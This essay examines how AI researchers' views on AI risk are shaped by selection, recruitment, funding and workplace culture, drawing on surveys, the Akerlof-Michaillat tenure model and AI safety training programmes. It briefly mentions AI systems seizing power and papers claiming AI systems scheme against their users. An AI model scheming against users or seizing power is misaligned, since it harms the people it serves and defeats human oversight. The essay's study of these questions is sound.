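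Published accounts of researchers changing their minds are far from a random sample, because journalists are more likely to report a change of mind than a settled opinion. Suppose that, among 10,000 established researchers, 300 become much more worried about AI in a year and 500 become much less worried. If journalists write about one in 50 of the first group and one in 500 of the second, readers will see six stories about alarm and one about reassurance, even though the field as a whole has become less worried. Something like this may have happened in 2023. Hinton and Bengio made headlines for their concerns around the time that ESPAI respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

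Fame also skews the evidence in other ways. A well-known professor can reach the public by resigning and giving interviews, while a junior engineer who comes to the same conclusion may tell only her friends. One person's repeated statements can look like several changes of mind, as Hinton's numbers do. A famous researcher who changes position may also persuade others, who are then counted as separate cases even though they share a cause.

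To estimate how often AI researchers change their minds, a researcher would have to choose the people before knowing what they came to think, for example by taking every author at a 2016 conference and asking all of them again, as Zhang and her colleagues did on a small scale. The list would include those who never changed their minds, those who became less worried, and those who have never spoken publicly about AI risk, who are probably the majority.

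## How are newcomers' views formed, and how much does their arrival prove?

Students learn a field from people who already have opinions about it, some of whom later decide which students get jobs. The economists Akerlof and Michaillat show in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018) that a false theory can survive any number of generations in such a system, even when the evidence slightly favours the true one.

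### A theory that outlives its believers

Two theories compete in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Every scientist with a permanent post (tenure) holds one of the two. These scientists train students, who adopt their supervisor's theory and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a randomly chosen tenured scientist decides. Rejected candidates leave the field, and tenured scientists eventually retire.

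Evaluators can't check the theory itself, so they judge the candidate's research. The better theory tends to produce better research, but skill and luck matter too. An unbiased evaluator has probability α of rejecting a candidate who holds the better theory and probability β of accepting one who holds the worse theory. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β, the chance of rejecting a candidate who holds the worse theory, the power of the field. If power is barely higher than α, evaluation hardly distinguishes the two kinds of candidate.

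The economists then add a bias, ε, towards candidates who share the evaluator's theory. An evaluator who holds the better theory multiplies both α and β by (1 − ε), and one who holds the worse theory multiplies both by (1 + ε). The bias is equally strong on both sides. If a share σ of tenured scientists hold the better theory, the average chances become

rejection of a candidate with the better theory = α(1 + ε − 2εσ)

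acceptance of a candidate with the worse theory = β(1 + ε − 2εσ)

As an invented example, let α be 0.4, β 0.5 and ε 0.2, and let 10 per cent of tenured scientists hold the better theory. Without bias, 60 per cent of candidates with the better theory would get tenure, against 50 per cent of the others. With bias, the chances of tenure are:

| | Evaluator holds the better theory | Evaluator holds the worse theory | Average |
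|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate holds the better theory | 68% | 52% | 53.6% |
| Candidate holds the worse theory | 40% | 60% | 58% |

Candidates with the better theory now do worse on average, because nine times in ten they face an opponent. If every tenured scientist trains the same number of students and then retires, the better theory's share falls from 10 per cent to 9.3 after one generation and to about 4 after ten. Whether it rises or falls depends on where it starts. The threshold is

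σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

which is 22 per cent here. If 30 per cent of tenured scientists had held the better theory at the start, it would have taken over the field.

Planck's principle holds strictly in this model, since nobody changes their mind and all change comes from turnover, yet the better theory can still lose. Retirements don't help it, because they remove believers in both theories at the same rate, but stronger evidence does. In the example, the better theory begins to gain ground if the chance of rejecting a candidate with the worse theory rises from 50 to 54 per cent.

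Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with astronomy. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, but few astronomers accepted it until Galileo's telescope revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were hard to reconcile with the old system. A profession can also ignore good evidence it already has. In 1961 the American surgeon George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than smaller operations. Seven years later, radical mastectomies still made up 86 per cent of breast cancer surgery. Trainee surgeons qualified by showing they could perform the operation, so Crile's figures had no bearing on who joined the profession.

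The economists conclude that a field's convergence on one theory doesn't show which theory is right, because in their model a field can converge on either. This applies to any field, including economics, where Milton Friedman had argued that continued use of a theory is a sign that it is valid.

Machine learning fits some of these assumptions better than others. The evidence on whether advanced AI will cause human extinction is weak, and hiring engineers for their coding skill doesn't test whether their views on extinction are correct. In the model, when evaluation can't distinguish the two theories at all, even a slight bias lets the theory that starts with a majority win. *Beetles*, an earlier working paper by Akerlof and Michaillat, applies the argument to hierarchical organisations, whose top ranks can fill with people who hold the wrong view.

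But the model's assumption that nobody changes their mind is false for AI researchers, many of whom changed their forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The model also doesn't help determine whether the field worries too little or too much, because a worried researcher can use it to explain why most of her colleagues are complacent, and a sceptic can use it to explain why AI safety organisations are full of alarmed people.

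### Forming opinions or attracting them

When nearly everyone in a workplace shares an opinion, they may have learned it there or brought it with them. *The natural selection of bad science* makes a similar distinction in explaining why scientists keep running studies too small to give reliable answers. Scientists may choose such studies because they lead to more publications. Or they may sincerely misunderstand statistics, and those whose misunderstandings happen to help their careers crowd out everyone else. Both explanations are probably partly right.

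A company changes a field's average opinion if it makes its researchers more worried, but not if it only hires people who were already worried. Imagine 100 academics whose mean estimate of AI risk is 10 per cent. The 20 most worried, whose mean is 30 per cent, leave for a company, and the remaining 80 have a mean of 5 per cent. A survey would find a 25-point gap between the company and the university, although nobody has changed their mind and the mean of all 100 is still 10 per cent. If the company had instead hired 20 typical academics and its culture had raised their estimates to 30 per cent, the overall mean would have risen to 14 per cent.

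Supervisors are the main influence on newcomers in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, but in AI students also influence supervisors. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network produces its answers, became so popular with students that some academics who study language took it up to meet the demand for supervisors, according to a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe cited in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Saphra also told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of people worried about existential risk as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student whose supervisor felt this way would have had good reason to choose another topic, whatever her own views.

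Pay probably does more to attract people than to change their views. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. People who think the work is too dangerous to do for any salary will turn the job down, which leaves the company with a less worried staff. A high salary may also give those who accept it a motive to believe the work is safe.

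Employers also affect what researchers say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous, come from one company and concern publications, which may be a poor guide to what staff believe.

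### A community that recruits

People who work on AI safety have built their own system for recruiting and training newcomers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and then takes a job building language models. They argue that online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community, and that how it recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. Their account explains how ideas spread, but it doesn't show how many students were already worried about AI before they joined a campus group.

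80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and recruits for the field, so it has an interest in reporting growth. It also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety jobs. Unless almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course, the two figures must be based on different definitions of AI safety work.

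Funding has grown even faster. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Its founders and many early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which nonetheless warns that a small circle of funders, colleagues and friends can mistake groupthink for truth.

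When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. This suggests that the projects work, but the funder ran its 2020 and 2023 surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Eli Rose, who worked on the 2020 survey, explains that it also sought out people who were likely to have been influenced recently. That is a sensible way to find out which projects are currently effective, but it will overstate how much they matter to the field as a whole. A project can also change someone's career without changing their beliefs, for example by giving a job to someone who was already worried about AI.

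The research fellowship MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. MATS says that 75 per cent of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS's analysis of its own selection process. With about 18 applicants for each place, it can choose people who would probably have worked in the field anyway.

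In a 2025 survey, 123 former fellows described what MATS had done for them. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Changed views about AI risk don't appear among the reported answers, perhaps because MATS didn't ask or because most applicants were already convinced. MATS could test whether the fellowship changes views by asking every applicant to estimate AI risk, then asking again a year later. Because it ranks applicants, it could compare those who just won a place with those who just missed one. If the fellowship forms opinions, the two groups' estimates should start out similar and then diverge.

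The AI safety community is probably too small to have moved the average estimate among machine learning researchers very far. Suppose that 1,000 AI safety workers all published at the venues ESPAI samples, making up about a twentieth of the roughly 20,000 authors invited. If they put AI risk at 34 per cent on average and everyone else put it at 18, they would raise the mean by 0.8 points. If they were also three times as likely as others to answer the survey, they would raise it by about 2.2 points, as much as the entire rise from 2023 to 2024. But most of them were already in the field in 2023, and only growth in their share of the answers could have contributed to the rise.

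### Companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems in an accelerating loop. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics were more divided, with several expecting major obstacles, and were more sceptical that growth would become explosive. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

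The interviews contain evidence that workplaces shape researchers' views and that they attract people who already hold those views. Some company researchers said working there had changed how they saw the pace of progress, because they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. They also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. A PhD student said academics who raise it risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That pressure could change what academics believe or only what they admit. But participants at the companies said "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which would create a divide even if neither workplace influenced anyone. More sceptical participants thought companies had a financial incentive to exaggerate, since they answer to investors.

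People who have left a company offer a possible test of whether working there forms opinions. If it does, their views might drift back towards the academics' after they leave, whereas opinions they held before they joined should last. The study included four former company researchers, whose views were mixed. That is too few to settle the matter, and some may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

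The sample is also unrepresentative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and had 25 participants, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They found most of the others through papers or workshops on subjects close to automated research, which tend to attract people who take the idea seriously. MATS funded the work. For the charts that compare groups, the researchers used an AI system, Anthropic's Claude, to classify each person's position from the transcripts.

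Researchers can also disagree about explosive growth without disagreeing about AI risk. In the 2023 ESPAI round, academic and industry researchers gave the same median answer to the extinction questions. A professor may doubt that AI will soon improve itself and still think it could eventually lead to disaster.

### What safety leaders think

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34. The median in ESPAI's 2024 round was 10 per cent, but its question has no deadline and covers only disasters caused by AI, while the summit's covers any cause before 2100.

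Leaders of a field devoted to preventing catastrophe can be expected to think catastrophe fairly likely. The organisers acknowledged that people who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention were probably overrepresented. A critic in the same community also objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and had circulated memos by prominent members that promoted some priorities. The organisers mainly disputed that the memos had shaped guests' answers, replying that many guests had probably answered before reading them.

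Selection hadn't made opinions uniform, though, and individual estimates ran from 5 to 95 per cent. On average, respondents slightly favoured spending less of the community's resources on preventing AI systems from seizing power for themselves, the danger most closely associated with AI safety. Nearly all of that preference came from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. Respondents overall agreed much more strongly on spending more to prevent people from using AI to seize power, which 73 per cent favoured.

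### Do more worried people mean more evidence?

Sceptics can object that recruits who joined because they were worried add numbers to the alarmed side but no independent judgement. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed why independence matters. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they decide independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. The students in Akerlof and Michaillat's model copy their professor in this way, so a thousand intellectual descendants of one professor count as a single opinion.

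Real recruits do some thinking of their own. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that agreement can be evidence even when people don't form their views completely independently. A disciple's agreement with a guru adds evidence if the disciple would have been less likely to agree had the guru been wrong, but not if the disciple believes whatever the guru says. By that standard, when a student reads the arguments about AI risk and accepts them, her agreement is some evidence for them if she could have rejected them. How much evidence it adds depends on how good she is at spotting a bad argument, which nobody has measured.

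Selection also weakens the evidence, even if every recruit thinks independently. Suppose that 30 in 100 able people who study an argument accept it if it is sound, and 15 in 100 if it is not. An organisation that employs only people who accept the argument can reach a staff of 1,000 in either case, after about 3,300 people have studied a sound argument or 6,700 an unsound one. An outsider can't tell the two cases apart from the 1,000 employees alone, and would also need to know how many people studied the argument without accepting it.

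BlueDot publishes something like the missing number. It has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them, about one in seven, went on to full-time AI safety work. But people who sign up for a course on AI safety are already interested, and many of those who took other jobs may also be worried about AI risk.

A sceptic who becomes worried about AI risk is usually better evidence than a newcomer who arrives worried, because admitting only worried people to the field can't explain why she changed her mind. She had already considered the question and had some stake in her old view. Many such changes are stronger evidence if they have separate causes. If 500 researchers raise their estimates after reading the same incident report, they have all responded to one piece of evidence, and the quality of the report matters more than the number of readers. Changes in the opposite direction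 count just as much, and in 2022–23 the average ESPAI respondent became less worried about an extremely bad outcome.

Worried researchers can reasonably answer the objection about recruits by pointing out that people who choose to build AI are selected too. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 equally able students who could become machine learning researchers think the technology could be catastrophic. If half of the unworried students enter the field and only a quarter of the worried ones do, the field gains 350 unworried researchers and 75 worried ones. About 18 per cent of the newcomers are worried, compared with 30 per cent of the original group. Selection could also work the other way, if worried students enter to make the technology safer, or if people who expect AI to be very powerful find the career more attractive and the danger more plausible.

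Averaging the views of safety researchers and AI developers would give the right answer only by luck, because nobody knows how strongly each group is selected for its views. A better sample would be people chosen without regard to their opinions. Researchers picked at random could be paid to spend a week studying the best arguments from each side, and report their estimates of the risk before and after.

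None of this shows that the recruits are wrong. A doctor who took up cancer research because her mother died of cancer is no less reliable on tumours, because other scientists can check her results. The same is true of AI safety researchers when outsiders check their work, but many of them bypass the usual publication channels. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, reported that one reason non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing at machine learning venues was that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Another group of researchers, quoted by Transformer, warned that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, had written most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme against their users. The warning is a reason to want replications by people who didn't share that expectation, though it doesn't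 refute the papers.

### Students or established researchers?

People who want the field to take AI risk more seriously disagree about whom to approach. The case for approaching students is mostly that it takes little effort to reach many of them. 80,000 Hours argues that an hour spent recruiting can produce many hours of research, and notes that BlueDot has reached 7,000 people with a staff of seven. Student groups also have a strong record. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project run by students at Stanford.

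The case for established researchers is that they have experience and legitimacy that newcomers lack. 80,000 Hours itself says that AI safety has many early-career people and few seasoned managers. One respondent to the 2026 leaders' survey thought it much more important to recruit experienced people, who can run organisations and use their networks to persuade others, and complained that most fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. Transformer adds that the field gave up academia's inherited legitimacy when it built its own institutions. Professors who take up the subject might restore some of it.

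Forecasts of AI progress also affect the choice. A student who begins a five-year PhD in 2026 will finish in 2031. Half of the safety leaders see a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do over 90 per cent of jobs by 2033, which would leave her only two years after her PhD. If HLMI arrives in 2042, the ESPAI date, she would have more than a decade, enough time to supervise students of her own. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore be the most eager to persuade researchers who already have posts.

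Recruiting students can also spread a view whether or not it is true. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of tenured scientists held the better theory, its supporters could have reversed its decline by each training 9 per cent more students than their opponents. But when the better theory started with 30 per cent support and was on course to win, its opponents could have defeated it by each training 6 per cent more. A well-funded training programme can give either side that advantage.

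Established researchers are harder than students to persuade without a good argument. They know the subject, they have other things to work on, and a fellowship is unlikely to change their lives. Age seems to be a smaller obstacle than Planck's saying implies, since seniority made little difference to concern about AI in the 2023 ESPAI round. Familiarity may be a bigger one. In the Harvard audience, people who had already heard a great deal about AI risk changed their views much less than those who had heard a little. If well-informed sceptics hear the best case for concern and don't change their minds, either they are stubborn or the case is weaker than its supporters think, and recruiters who approach only students won't find out which.
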